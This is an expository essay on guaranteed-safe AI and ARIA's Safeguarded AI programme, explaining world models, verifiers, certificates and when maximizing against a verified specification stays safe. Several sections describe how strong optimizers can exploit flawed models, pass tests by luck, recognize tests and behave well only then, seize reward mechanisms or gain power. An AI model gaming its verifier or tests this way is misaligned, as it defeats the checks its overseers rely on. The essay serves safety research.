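# When Maximizing Against a Verified Safety Specification Would Be Safe

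## Guaranteed-safe AI and the problem of strong optimization

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for making AI systems safe by proof rather than by testing alone. Developers would deploy a system only with a quantitative guarantee, ideally a mathematical proof, that its effects on the world stay within limits people have written down in advance. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) gave the family its name and usual definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They object that testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain. They note that evaluators spent several months on ChatGPT, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They would like AI to follow the example of civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

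The proposal also bears on an older worry in AI safety that a system optimizing very hard for almost any goal becomes dangerous. If a proof covers everything a system can cause, it should not matter how hard anyone searched for that system. Whether this is right depends on what the proof assumes.

### The parts of the guarantee

Suppose a controller runs a regional power grid. Every few seconds it receives readings of voltage, frequency and load and sends commands to generators and switches. The rule that turns readings into commands is the *policy*. Engineers optimize, verify and deploy the policy, which may well be a neural network that nobody can interpret. A *task score* measures how well a policy does its job. For the grid, it might be based on the cost of a year's electricity, with lower costs scoring higher.

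The *world model* is a mathematical description of what can happen on the grid, and with what probabilities, when a policy runs. Some uncertainties can be quantified, such as how often lightning hits a given line. When nobody has a reliable probability, as with how households will respond to a new tariff, the model can allow a range of responses, and the proof has to hold for every one of them. Uncertainty without probabilities is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating human behaviour in particular this way, since there may be no model of people that is both accurate and understandable to people.

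Suppose that real demand never jumps by more than 10% in a minute and that the model allows jumps of up to 15%. The model then *over-approximates* reality, because it allows everything reality can do and more. This makes the controller somewhat less efficient, since it has to guard against jumps that never come, but it endangers nobody. A model that allowed jumps of only up to 5% could be dangerous, because the controller might not guard against larger jumps that do occur. In formal verification, a model is *sound* if it omits no real behaviour.

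The *safety specification* formally states which courses of events are acceptable, or how probable the unacceptable ones may be. For the grid, it might require that the probability of a blackout hitting more than 100,000 homes be at most 1 in 10,000 per year. A specification is *complete* if no unacceptable course of events satisfies it. The blackout rule is incomplete because a controller could satisfy it while cutting off one hospital every night. Completeness still requires much less than writing down everything people value.

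The *verifier* accepts or rejects the claim that a policy meets the specification in the world model. It is sound if it never accepts a false claim, though it may reject plenty of true ones. Its evidence is a *certificate*, an object that anyone can check. One useful sort assigns a number B(x), never negative, to each state x of the grid. Suppose B meets three conditions:

- In the starting state, B is at most 0.0001.
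- In every state where a large blackout has occurred, B is at least 1.
- From any state, under the policy's commands and under every response the model allows, the expected value of B one step later is no higher than its value now.

Then the probability of ever reaching a large blackout is at most 0.0001, because a non-negative quantity that does not grow on average has at most a one in ten thousand chance of ever climbing from 0.0001 to 1. Mathematicians call such a B a supermartingale. The check covers only one step ahead, but the bound holds for the whole future. If the best B anyone can find starts at 1, the same reasoning shows only that the risk is at most 100%, a true but useless result called a *vacuous bound*.

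Finding a good B may take an enormous search. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a British research programme, Ammann uses the example of a neural network controlling a power grid to explain why this need not make the approach unworkable. A closed-form proof that the network keeps the grid stable may be out of reach, but an AI system can train a second network to serve as the certificate. A small trusted program can then check the certificate with far less computation than it took to find, so nobody has to trust the system that found it.

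Dalrymple and colleagues state the definition twice, once in words and once in symbols. In words, their Definition 3.1 calls a system guaranteed safe if it has a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from a world model, a specification and a verifier (or from sets or distributions of models and specifications), under three criteria:

- The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which collective deliberation should ideally settle.
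- The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. A proof certificate qualifies, and so does a bound on probability or a guarantee that holds in the limit of more computation.
- The world model covers all potential future effects of the system and its environment that matter to the specification and, "if feasible", conservatively over-approximates them.

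The formal version defines each part as a function. A policy π takes the history of observations and actions and returns a probability distribution over the next action. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over the next state and observation. If the set has one member, m is an ordinary probabilistic model; a larger set represents Knightian uncertainty. A specification ψ gives each pair (π, m) a number between 0 and 1, which for the grid could be the worst-case probability of avoiding a large blackout. A verifier V computes or estimates that number and may return a range, such as "between 0.99993 and 1". The system counts as guaranteed safe if V(π, m) lies in a permissible set, here the numbers from 0.9999 upward.

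The symbolic version includes no task score and doesn't mention how anyone found π. Dalrymple and colleagues emphasize that their approach is agnostic about how developers produced the system, and that the guarantee stands even if the system remains uninterpretable. The symbolic version also has nothing that ties m to the actual grid. Only the third criterion of the verbal definition does that, and it is qualified by "if feasible". A policy can therefore meet every symbolic condition and still black out a city because the model left out a failure that happens in reality. Such a policy is *falsely accepted*, meaning that it passes verification but is unsafe in reality because some assumption of the proof does not hold for it. The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it appears to mean.

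### Why many researchers fear maximizers

The economist Charles Goodhart introduced the idea behind Goodhart's law in 1975. Its popular form is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Suppose a grid operator scores controllers partly by how few outages the smart meters report. Among a handful of ordinary controllers, fewer reported outages probably do mean fewer outages. If the operator searches through billions of candidates, the top of the ranking may fill up with controllers that cause outages the meters fail to record, since those can score better than any controller that only prevents outages. The measure has not changed, but the larger search has reached controllers for which a good score no longer means fewer outages.

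A *maximizer* is a selection procedure that takes the policy with the highest task score. If there is a verifier, it takes the highest-scoring policy that the verifier accepts. Dalrymple and colleagues summarize the case for fearing powerful maximizers in three points. First, people have to formalize what they want before a machine can solve an open-ended problem, and the formal version usually fails to capture all of it. Second, even a correct goal may not carry over into the trained system. For example, a system can maximize a reward that humans hand out by taking control of the mechanism that hands it out. Third, greater intelligence is a large advantage when interests conflict, as when a chess grandmaster plays a novice. They can cite both experiments on existing systems and theoretical results for the first two points. The third relies on analogies to chess and to humanity's position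 among the animals, and it seems to me that a proof of safety would make it unnecessary to settle.

A further concern is that, in an uncertain world, a system can always raise the probability of a desired outcome by gaining power, as Dalrymple's *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023) points out. A search for the controller with the highest probability of uninterrupted supply will favour controllers that acquire more reserve plants, and eventually neighbouring grids, to gain the last fractions of a percent.

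Researchers who take these arguments seriously have often proposed optimizing less. A *satisficer* takes any accepted policy whose task score reaches a set threshold. A *quantilizer* draws at random from the top fraction q of a reference distribution of policies, such as the best 10% of the controllers that human engineers might design. This limits how much more likely a disastrous policy is than it was in the reference distribution.

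The proof tradition seems to make such restraint pointless. If every accepted controller is safe, the operator may as well take the cheapest, since a more expensive one wastes money without saving anyone. But the people who built the tradition have not consistently taken this view. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that Goodhart's law applies to safety specifications too, so a specification may need to be highly accurate when the system under it plans or optimizes strongly. They also require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, "in order to relieve optimisation pressure". Dalrymple's list goes further and caps the score at a reasonable probability of success, for example 98%. Extra power does not raise the score above the cap, so on that part of the score a maximizer behaves like a satisficer with a threshold of 98%. The list also penalizes pushing the world away from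 the course it would take if no powerful AI system acted. Either these precautions are redundant, or their author expected some assumption of the proof to fail.

### From the Open Agency Architecture to Safeguarded AI

David Dalrymple, a software engineer who goes by "davidad", sketched the plan in December 2022 under the name Open Agency Architecture. He based it on Eric Drexler's Open Agency Model, which treats specifying a problem, solving it and checking the solution as separate tasks. The list of core safety problems followed in August 2023 and proposes an answer within the architecture to each of its thirteen problems. For instance, developers would specify the absence of a catastrophe and a few bounded tasks, such as supplying clean water, rather than human values. A shutdown timer would let people change course periodically. Dalrymple conceded that specifying even the absence of a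 catastrophe would take a lot of effort.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is a position paper from May 2024 with seventeen authors, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. It gathers several existing research agendas under one definition and reports no new system or experiment.

By then Dalrymple had funding to try the idea from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. ARIA published the first thesis of its Safeguarded AI programme in early 2024 and backed the programme with £59m. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes the aim as a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits for a given application, such as balancing an electricity grid. The programme's political aim was to use working examples to build a consensus that powerful AI should reach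 the world only through such gatekeepers. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the theory teams responsible for the mathematics work on languages in which people, and later AI systems, can model application domains and soundly over-approximate them. ARIA (2025) offered a single award of £18m for a separate machine-learning strand, which would build the AI capabilities.

ARIA never made that award. In a November 2025 interview published by ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had exceeded his expectations. He now expected many of the capabilities that the £18m was meant to fund to arrive by default, and he thought it more likely than not that the selection would have ended with no winner. ARIA later dropped a planned funding round for physical applications too because, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page,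 the pace of progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper does little good if people can get the same capabilities without one. According to Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, Dalrymple told *The Guardian* in January 2026 that the science needed to rely on advanced systems was unlikely to arrive in time given the economic pressure, and that the next best thing was to control and mitigate the downsides.

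Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, is now its director, and Dalrymple is its technical advisor. Under her thesis, version 2.0, the £18m moves from machine learning to tooling, meaning open-source software that many AI agents can use to write and check formal models and proofs. Ammann thinks timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow is less likely than before, and she is turning the programme towards making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. A precedent is HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, in which formally verified components withstood sustained attack by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Writing proofs has historically taken disproportionately more effort as systems get larger, and she hopes AI will change that. The programme ends in late 2027.

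The newest step is a call for "Blue Teams", which ARIA opened on 4 September 2026. The teams are to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its key properties, and a central red team will attack each result. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* lists £20m for three to six teams, at roughly £2.5m to £3.5m each. The autumn version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives 31 October as the cut-off for the first batch and 30 November as the date for notifying applicants.

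This is a long way from certifying the policy of a very capable agent acting in the wider world, and success with firewalls would be little evidence that the approach works for power grids, let alone whole economies. But the claim about strong optimization still applies at this smaller scale. An AI agent that searches for code a proof checker will accept is optimizing against that checker. Dalrymple argued in the 2025 interview that a trusted proof checker is much harder to game than a set of tests, because the agent has to prove its code correct for all cases, not only the ones someone thought to test. Ammann adds the most important qualification, that as AI takes over the search for proofs, more of the trust rests on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people still have to get right.

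## Why a proven-safe policy would be safe however hard it was optimized

Under four premises, a policy that has been proven safe is safe however hard it was optimized. The proof of this theorem takes only a few lines, so the premises deserve most of the attention.

### The theorem and its proof

Take the grid controller again and write π for its policy. A *course of events* is a complete history of the grid while π runs, with every reading, command, fault and blackout. R(π) is the set of courses that can really happen when π runs, and M(π) is the set that the world model allows. S is the set of courses that satisfy the safety specification, and G is the set that people would find acceptable. The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on its left is also in the set on its right. The premises are:

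1. The world model omits nothing that an accepted policy can cause: R(π) ⊆ M(π) for every π that the verifier accepts.
2. The specification is complete: S ⊆ G.
3. The verifier is sound: if it accepts π, then M(π) ⊆ S.
4. The policy that runs on the grid is the policy that the verifier accepted.

The conclusion is that every accepted policy is safe. In symbols, for every accepted π,

R(π) ⊆ M(π) ⊆ S ⊆ G.

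The proof applies to any accepted controller π and any course of events that could follow on the grid after engineers install it. The course is in R(π) because the installed controller is the one that passed. It is also in M(π) because the model omits nothing. The verifier accepts only true claims, so the course satisfies the specification. Everything that satisfies the specification is acceptable, so the course is acceptable.

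The proof does not depend on how π was found. Maximizers and satisficers both return a policy from A, the set of accepted policies. Searching ten billion controllers instead of ten may change which one is returned, but it will still be in A. Even a saboteur who searched A for the most harmful controller would find only safe ones.

For the guarantee to be this general, the premises about the model and the verifier have to hold for every policy the search could reach, including ones that no engineer would think of writing. If a model is right about 99 controllers in 100, a controller drawn at random will usually be fine. But a maximizer picks the controller with the highest score, which may be the one the model is wrong about, so the theorem can't guarantee that its choice is safe. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) makes this objection to guaranteed-safe AI, arguing that a policy can pass verification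 and still be catastrophic if the model is fundamentally misspecified.

Formal verification relies on the first link of the chain, R(π) ⊆ M(π), whenever it replaces a complicated system with a simpler model. *AbsSynthe* (2014) applies this link to automatically constructed controllers. The tool treats control as a game against the environment, and its central theorem is that a controller that wins a conservative abstraction of the game also wins the original. The guarantee therefore holds even though the tool optimizes directly against the abstraction to find a controller.

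A proof about an over-approximate model, which may include courses of events that can't really happen, carries over to the real system only for some kinds of specification. *Partial Predicate Abstraction and Counter-Example Guided Refinement* (2017) relies on this for a logic called ACTL, whose statements are about every possible course of events, as in "the frequency never leaves its permitted band". The requirement "it always remains possible for operators to restore supply by hand" is different, because it needs only one course at each point that leads to restored supply. The model might include courses in which the manual switch works when the real switch would have jammed, so the requirement could hold in the model and fail on the grid. Engineers can often avoid this problem by rewording the requirement as a claim about every course, for instance "whenever operators throw the switch,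 supply returns within an hour".

### Software from untrusted sources

Computer scientists already use theorems of this kind to get guarantees about software whose producer they don't trust. Compilers, which translate programs into machine code, are complicated and sometimes wrong when they optimize the code heavily. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009) describes a way to leave the compiler unverified and add a validator, a second program that compares each output with the source. If the validator can't establish that the two agree, the user gets an error message instead of code. Leroy shows that if the validator is proved sound, the combination is as trustworthy as a compiler with its own proof of correctness. The compiler can then use any optimization its designers like, since a mistake leads to an error message, never wrong code. In a related scheme, *proof-carrying code*,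 the producer supplies a certificate with the program, and the user needs to trust only the checker.

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies the same idea to AI agents, but verifies the layer of ordinary software through which an agent acts on the world, not the AI itself. It does this using a small framework called PocketFlow. The proof treats the AI as a procedure with no body, which may return any action of the permitted type at any step. It shows that each step of the real software matches a step of an abstract model, and that whenever the abstract step obeys the safety policy, the real one does too. By induction, the proof covers every sequence of actions an agent could produce, however hard it was optimized. The AI's training, prompts and way of choosing actions are therefore outside the trusted base.

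The tradeoff is a narrow scope. Moon and Varshney assume that every external effect passes through the verified layer, and they can cover only properties that can be stated in terms of actions, recorded events and the system's state. This includes a ban on unauthorized network traffic but not a ban on lying. For a power grid, this would help only if a rule about individual commands were enough to prevent blackouts. Usually it isn't, because a command's safety depends on what the grid does next, so the proof needs a world model.

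### The version with probabilities

No controller can promise that a large blackout will never happen, so a realistic specification limits the probability of one. The theorem survives with small changes. M(π) is now a set of probability distributions over courses of events, one for each way the model allows the world to behave. Write P\* for the true distribution when π runs, U for the set of unacceptable courses, F for the courses that the specification counts as failures, and δ for the highest permitted probability of failure. The first three premises become:

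1. The true distribution P\* is in M(π), for every accepted π.
2. Every unacceptable course counts as a failure, U ⊆ F, and δ is a level of risk that people accept.
3. The verifier accepts π only if P(F) ≤ δ for every distribution P in M(π).

The fourth is unchanged. Then, for every accepted π,

P\*(U) ≤ P\*(F) ≤ sup P(F) ≤ δ,

where "sup" stands for the worst case, the largest value (or the limit of the values) that P(F) takes over the distributions in M(π). Each inequality uses one premise. Nothing in the chain refers to the task score or to the number of candidates.

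The mathematics behind this is the theory of *robust Markov decision processes*, models of step-by-step decisions in which the exact probabilities are unknown. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes such a model as a game. The decision-maker chooses actions, and an imaginary opponent called "nature" chooses the probabilities from a permitted set, such as "anything between 0.1 and 0.9", to make the outcome as bad as possible. If the real probabilities are in the set, the opponent could have chosen them, so the policy can do no worse in the real world than it does against the opponent.

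This argument also applies when the engineers are unsure whether the set contains the true model. An exercise in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes by Grand-Clément (2026), is to show that the best robust policy keeps its worst-case guarantee with at least the probability that the true model lies in the set. The reasoning applies to every accepted policy at once, because whether the set contains the true model doesn't depend on which policy anyone picks. If the set contains the true model with probability 99%, then with probability at least 99% all the accepted policies are within the limit together, no matter how many of them an optimizer searches.

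Dalrymple and colleagues give a rougher correction for doubts about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For long-running systems, ε must be very small. A grid controller that issues commands every five seconds takes about 6.3 million steps a year, so keeping (1 − ε)ⁿ at 99.99% over a year would require an ε of about 1.6 in 100 billion. This ε also has to hold for whichever policy the search returns, because the frequency of the model's errors, unlike whether a fixed set contains the truth, can depend on where the policy takes the grid.

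The probabilistic theorem fits the symbolic definition in Appendix B of Dalrymple and colleagues' paper as follows. Running π through the world model m step by step gives the set M(π). The specification's value ψ(π, m) is 1 minus the worst-case probability of failure, and the permissible values run from 1 − δ to 1.

Besides not tying m to reality, the definition is looser than the theorem in two ways. It lets ψ be any function of the policy and the model with values between 0 and 1, whereas the theorem needs a ψ that cannot rise when the model allows more possibilities. The worst case over a set has this property, but an average doesn't, because adding many harmless possibilities improves the average even though the dangerous one remains. The definition also lets the verifier "estimate" ψ, whereas the theorem needs a true bound. Dalrymple and colleagues rate verifiers on a scale from 0 to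 10, where a sound bound on the probability of failure appears only at Level 9, although they also count Level 8 as a strong guarantee. Meeting Appendix B's definition of a guaranteed-safe system is therefore not enough for the theorem's conclusion to follow.

### Why passing a test is different

Suppose engineers instead run each controller through 300 independent simulated emergencies and accept it if it handles all of them. A controller that fails 1% of the time passes with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the engineers chose one controller before testing it, a pass would be fairly good evidence that its failure rate is below 1%.

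If a search tries 10,000 controllers that each fail 1% of the time, about 490 will pass the test by luck. Even with only 60 such controllers, the chance that at least one passes is about 95%. If unsafe controllers also tend to cost less to run, perhaps because they keep less power in reserve, a maximizer will tend to pick one of the lucky ones over a safe controller that also passed. Each unsafe policy has some chance of passing a test, but no chance of passing a sound verifier, however many policies are tried.

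This effect is well documented for language models that write code. A common way to improve results is to let the model try a problem many times and keep a program that passes a set of unit tests, which run it on chosen inputs. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) warns that such tests treat the program as a black box and are less comprehensive than proof checkers, so wrong programs can pass. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) assigned a penalty to programs that passed the tests but contained subtle bugs, and found that the benefit of further attempts soon shrank and could turn negative. Models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and programs that passed on the remaining hard tasks were more likely to be wrong. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites earlier findings that false positives limit the accuracy repeated attempts can reach, and that the best number of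 attempts is often small.

Engineers can partly correct for selection by counting the candidates or holding back some tests. With 10,000 candidates, testing each controller on 1,215 emergencies instead of 300 leaves less than a 5% chance that any with a 1% failure rate will pass. A million candidates would need only 1,673 emergencies each. Alternatively, the engineers can test the winner on 300 emergencies that weren't used in the search. Counting candidates is hard when the search consists of training a neural network, because training adjusts the policy a little at a time and produces no list of rejected alternatives. Rare failures are even harder to rule out by testing. To get the same 95% confidence that one controller causes large blackouts in fewer than 1 in 10,000 years, the engineers would need about 30,000 simulated years without a large blackout.

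More trials don't help if they differ from real use. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a self-driving car may complete a million test miles safely and then meet human drivers who have grown used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. They also worry about a system that recognizes features found only in tests and behaves well whenever it sees them. A proof's guarantee can also fail if the world model leaves out the aggressive drivers, but a written model at least gives critics an assumption to find and challenge. Recognizing tests wouldn't help a system pass a sound verifier, because the proof covers how the policy behaves under every input the model allows, whether or not the input looks like a test.

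### A maximizer at the limit

Suppose a maximizer with a sound world model is choosing between two routes for a delivery drone. Route A yields a reward of 10 per trip, and its crash risk in the model is at most 0.4%. Route B yields a reward of 14, with a crash risk of at most 3%. The specification permits a crash risk of at most 1% per trip.

The policy may choose at random, taking route B with probability m and route A otherwise. Its crash risk is then at most

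0.4% × (1 − m) + 3% × m = 0.4% + 2.6% × m,

and its average pay is 10 + 4m. The risk bound stays within 1% as long as m is at most 0.6/2.6, or about 0.23.

| Share of trips on route B | Upper bound on crash risk | Average pay | Verifier's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40% | 10.00 | accept |
| 0.10 | 0.66% | 10.40 | accept |
| 0.23 | 1.00% | 10.92 | accept |
| 0.50 | 1.70% | 12.00 | reject |
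| 1 | 3.00% | 14.00 | reject |

A maximizer picks m = 0.23, right at the limit. The 0.4% and 3% figures are upper bounds, so they already allow for the small estimation errors that tend to make engineers dislike designs at a limit. The drone crashes on about 0.7% of its trips if the true risks are 0.3% and 2%, and on just under 1%, which is still permitted, if they equal the bounds. A stronger search could consider policies that also account for wind, traffic or the time of day, and it might find one that scores higher. The verifier would accept that policy only if its risk bound were also 1% or less. All this depends on the bounds being true. If route B were riskier than 3%, the maximizer's choice could exceed the limit.

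"Safe" in the theorem means within the limit, and a maximizer takes as much risk as the limit permits if doing so raises its score. Flying only route A would cause at most 4 crashes per 1,000 trips on average, while the maximizer's policy may cause 10. The people who set the limit should therefore choose a level of risk they would accept in full, not one they expect the system to stay well below. They should also specify whether the limit applies before or after the random choice of route. At m = 0.23 the risk is within 1% before the choice, but it may be as high as 3% on trips that go by route B. If the risk must also be within 1% after the choice, only route A qualifies.

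### What the theorem does not promise

The theorem would still be true if the verifier rejected every policy. Leroy similarly notes that a compiler that always reports an error counts as "verified, although useless". A world model that allowed anything to happen would leave out no possibility, but no policy could meet a meaningful specification in it.

A cautious model can reduce the payoff even when the verifier accepts a policy. Suppose that route B's true crash risk is only 0.9%. Flying it on every trip would then respect the limit and yield 14 per trip. But because the model can establish only that the risk is at most 3%, the best policy the verifier accepts yields an average of 10.92, which is 3.08 less per trip. If the best available bound for route A were 1.2% instead of 0.4%, no mixture of the two routes would pass, and the drone would stay on the ground.

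A drone can stay grounded while engineers look for a controller that passes verification, but a power grid needs a controller in the meantime, and the theorem doesn't cover that one. Dalrymple and colleagues raise a similar problem for systems already in use, since switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous. They want such systems to have a trustworthy backup that can bring them to a safe state, but that backup also needs a safety argument.

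Some safe policies will fail verification because the calculation is too hard. Grand-Clément gives a proof that, for general sets of possible probabilities, even deciding whether a fixed policy's worst-case return falls below a given number can be NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case and most experts doubt there is one. The problem becomes much easier if the probabilities in each state can vary independently of those in other states, a property called *rectangularity*. Engineers can often make a set rectangular by enlarging it. For example, a storm that threatens a real grid's power lines also drives its wind turbines, but a rectangular model might allow a storm at the lines and calm air at the turbines. The larger set still contains the true probabilities, so the guarantee holds, but the bound is looser and fewer policies pass.

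Operating systems already let users load small programs, called BPF programs, into the kernel (the core of the system) if a built-in verifier accepts them. The verifier's default analysis rejects some safe programs. *Keel* (2026) presents a checker that accepts such programs if they come with a proof. An earlier attempt, ExoBPF, disbanded after its proofs turned out to be very large. Soundness only keeps unsafe programs out, so getting the safe ones accepted took separate work.

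The theorem also covers only what a policy does once it is running. If a very capable AI system carries out the search, that system runs on real computers and may affect the world before the verifier has checked any of its proposals. Dalrymple and colleagues address part of this problem in their plan for an AI that writes proofs, which would interact only with a formal theorem prover and could only add proven facts to a library.

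## What maximizing does when the assumptions only nearly hold

A developer will rarely be able to show that a proof's assumptions hold for every policy a search could reach. A more realistic goal is a world model that is right about nearly all of them. When a maximizer chooses the policy, how much that accuracy helps depends on how highly the few exceptions score.

### How selection changes the risk

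Suppose an operator draws some grid controllers at random from those the verifier accepts, compares their task scores and installs the one that scores highest. If all the accepted controllers are safe, the theorem applies and the operator can compare as many as she likes.

Now suppose that 1 in 10,000 accepted controllers is falsely accepted. If these controllers score no better or worse than the rest, the winner is unsafe with probability 1 in 10,000, whether the operator compares ten controllers or ten billion. A mistake in how the model handles leap days might produce false acceptances like these, since it could cause a blackout without making a controller any cheaper to run.

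If the falsely accepted controllers always score higher than the others, the winner is unsafe whenever the draw contains at least one of them. With k controllers in the draw, the probability of that is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ᵏ,

which is 63% for 10,000 controllers and over 99.99% for 100,000. What matters is roughly the share of falsely accepted controllers multiplied by k, so making the model ten times better only pays for a search ten times larger. To keep the risk below 1% while comparing a million controllers, the share would have to be below 1 in 100 million.

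It is an extreme assumption that falsely accepted controllers always score higher than ordinary ones. In the third column below, scores instead follow a bell curve and falsely accepted controllers score three standard deviations higher on average, so many of them still score below good ordinary controllers.

| Controllers compared | Risk if unsafe ones score the same | Risk if they average three standard deviations higher | Risk if they always score higher |
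|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.7% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 19% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 56% | over 99.99% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 91% | nearly 100% |

With an average advantage of only one standard deviation, the best of a million controllers would have about a 0.8% chance of being unsafe, which is 80 times the original share but far from certain. The risk therefore depends heavily on the size of the advantage, which developers usually won't know. Random sampling is also a weaker form of optimization than training, which follows whatever raises the score and so may reach a rare high-scoring policy much sooner.

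Selection can even reduce the risk. Suppose the model leaves out how often old generators break down, and old generators are also expensive to run. A search for the cheapest controller will then favor controllers that use old generators less, so the model's omission matters less.

However, there is a general reason to expect the opposite. Precautions cost money, and a controller that keeps less power in reserve is cheaper to run. If the model exaggerates a danger, the verifier rejects controllers that would have been fine, so they are never installed. But when the model understates a danger, the verifier accepts controllers that skip a precaution they need, and skipping it improves their score. The dangerous errors that get past the verifier therefore disproportionately save money.

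### The drone with a wrong model

The delivery drone's two routes are a small example of this. Route A earns 10 per trip with a crash risk of at most 0.4%, and route B earns 14 with a risk of at most 3% according to the model. The specification permits a risk of at most 1%. Suppose route A's true risk equals its bound, but route B's is 10%, perhaps because the model omits the wind between two towers.

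| Share of trips on route B | Crash risk according to the model | True crash risk | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40% | 0.40% | 10.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.53% | 0.88% | 10.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.66% | 1.36% | 10.40 |
| 0.23 | 1.00% | 2.6% | 10.92 |

The verifier accepts all four policies, but only those that send at most 6.25% of trips by route B actually keep crashes within the 1% limit. The maximizer sends 23% of trips by route B, and the drone crashes on 2.6% of its trips. Pay and true risk both rise down the table, so the policy with the highest score is also the most dangerous one that the verifier accepts.

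A mistake of the same size could be harmless elsewhere. If the model were just as wrong about a third route that paid 9 and looked no safer than route A, a maximizer would never fly it. The danger of an error depends on whether it makes an attractive option look safe, which the model's overall accuracy doesn't measure.

### What a small error rate has to mean

The same problem affects (1 − ε)ⁿ, the correction that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest for imperfect models. If ε is 0.001 and the policy runs for 100 steps, this gives 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%.

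Suppose that at each step, if the model has been right so far, it goes wrong with probability at most ε. Then the probability that it is still right after n steps is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The proof applies as long as the model is right, so this is also a lower bound on the probability that the system stays safe. The bound is pessimistic in one respect, since it counts every error as a safety failure and many errors would be harmless.

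But the estimate can fail if ε is only an average over policies. Suppose there are 1,000 accepted policies, and the model is never wrong about 999 of them but wrong at every step about the last one. The average error rate is 0.001 per step, which would give a lower bound of 90% on the probability. If the last policy has the highest score, a maximizer selects it, so the correct value of ε is 1 and the lower bound is zero.

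A less extreme version is more likely in practice. Suppose the grid model is wrong only when two particular power lines both run at full load. Existing controllers put the grid in that state in one step out of 1,000. A maximizer finds that this state saves money and puts the grid there in one step out of 20. ε rises from 0.001 to 0.05, and the guarantee over 100 steps falls from 90% to 0.6%, although the model hasn't changed. Engineers who check the model against records from existing controllers will still measure an error rate of 0.001. A search for something better than the existing controllers tends to reach states that are rare in those records, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that many machine-learning methods are prone to being confidently incorrect in novel situations.

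Maximizing doesn't increase the risk that the model as a whole is wrong. If there is a 99% chance that the model is right about *all* policies, there is at least a 99% chance that it is right about the one the maximizer chooses. But if the model is known to be right about only 99% of policies, the maximizer may choose one of the others. Dalrymple and colleagues answer worries about the world's complexity by saying that a model should include uncertainty about itself, which the verifier then takes into account. That works if the uncertainty concerns the whole model or covers the situations the chosen policy will lead to. Anyone who quotes a figure like 99% should say whether it is a probability or a share of policies.

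### "Adversarial pressure on your theorem"

A version of this worry came up in the comments on *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, the post in which davidad (Dalrymple) introduced his plan. One commenter summarized part of the plan as a search for a logical statement whose proof would solve a practical task, such as putting two strawberries that are identical down to their cells on a plate, with no other large effect on the world. The proof would have to hold for every model in a set. The hope is that for any policy with a harmful side effect, at least one of the models includes that effect, so no proof exists.

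The commenter was explaining the idea rather than defending it, and listed some obvious difficulties, including that "something that can find that policy is putting adversarial pressure on your theorem". An AI system clever enough to find a policy that does the job may also find one that satisfies the theorem in a way its writers never imagined. This can happen without any hostility if the system prefers high scores. The commenter also thought such a theorem might be useful even if it couldn't withstand a superintelligent adversary, and that if the approach works, there should be a toy example that shows it.

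The post's defences protect different assumptions. davidad wants AI systems to speed up the verifier in ways that can't affect its correctness. If that succeeds, the pressure can't break it. A verified simulator would also give the learning algorithm "pessimized" runs, in which things go as badly as the model permits. That closes the gap between a typical run and the worst run in the model, but no simulator can produce a storm that the model leaves out.

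Another proposal is to test the model before any policy search begins. Some of the AI services that help to write the model would look for sequences of events that it allows but that people would find very surprising. This should be good at exposing wrong physics, such as objects that move without being touched. To find omissions, the services would also need to look for plausible events that the model forbids, which is harder because the model can't be used to generate them.

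davidad expected that if any of the plan's main hypotheses failed, people would be able to detect it before deployment, so that the attempt would be a flop and not a catastrophe. This seems right for one kind of failure. If nobody can build a model tight enough for any useful policy to pass, everyone will notice. A model that accepts useful policies and is wrong about the one with the highest score looks like a success until the policy runs.

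### Planners that exploit their models

For decades, researchers in robotics and game-playing have seen optimizers take advantage of errors in models. They call this *model exploitation*. It is a particular problem in model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a model of its surroundings from data and then plans or trains inside it. *RENEW* (2026) describes model exploitation as the field's central vulnerability, because a policy can discover transitions that the model misestimates and earn high returns that don't carry over to the real environment.

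*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives some of the history. Jakobi and colleagues wrote about the gap between simulated and real robots in 1995, and Schneider wrote about exploiting uncertain models in control in 1996. The phrase "model exploitation" became standard after work by Ha and Schmidhuber in 2018 and Janner and colleagues in 2019. Economists call a related problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who warned in 1976 that a policy based on an estimated model of the economy can fail because people adapt to the policy.

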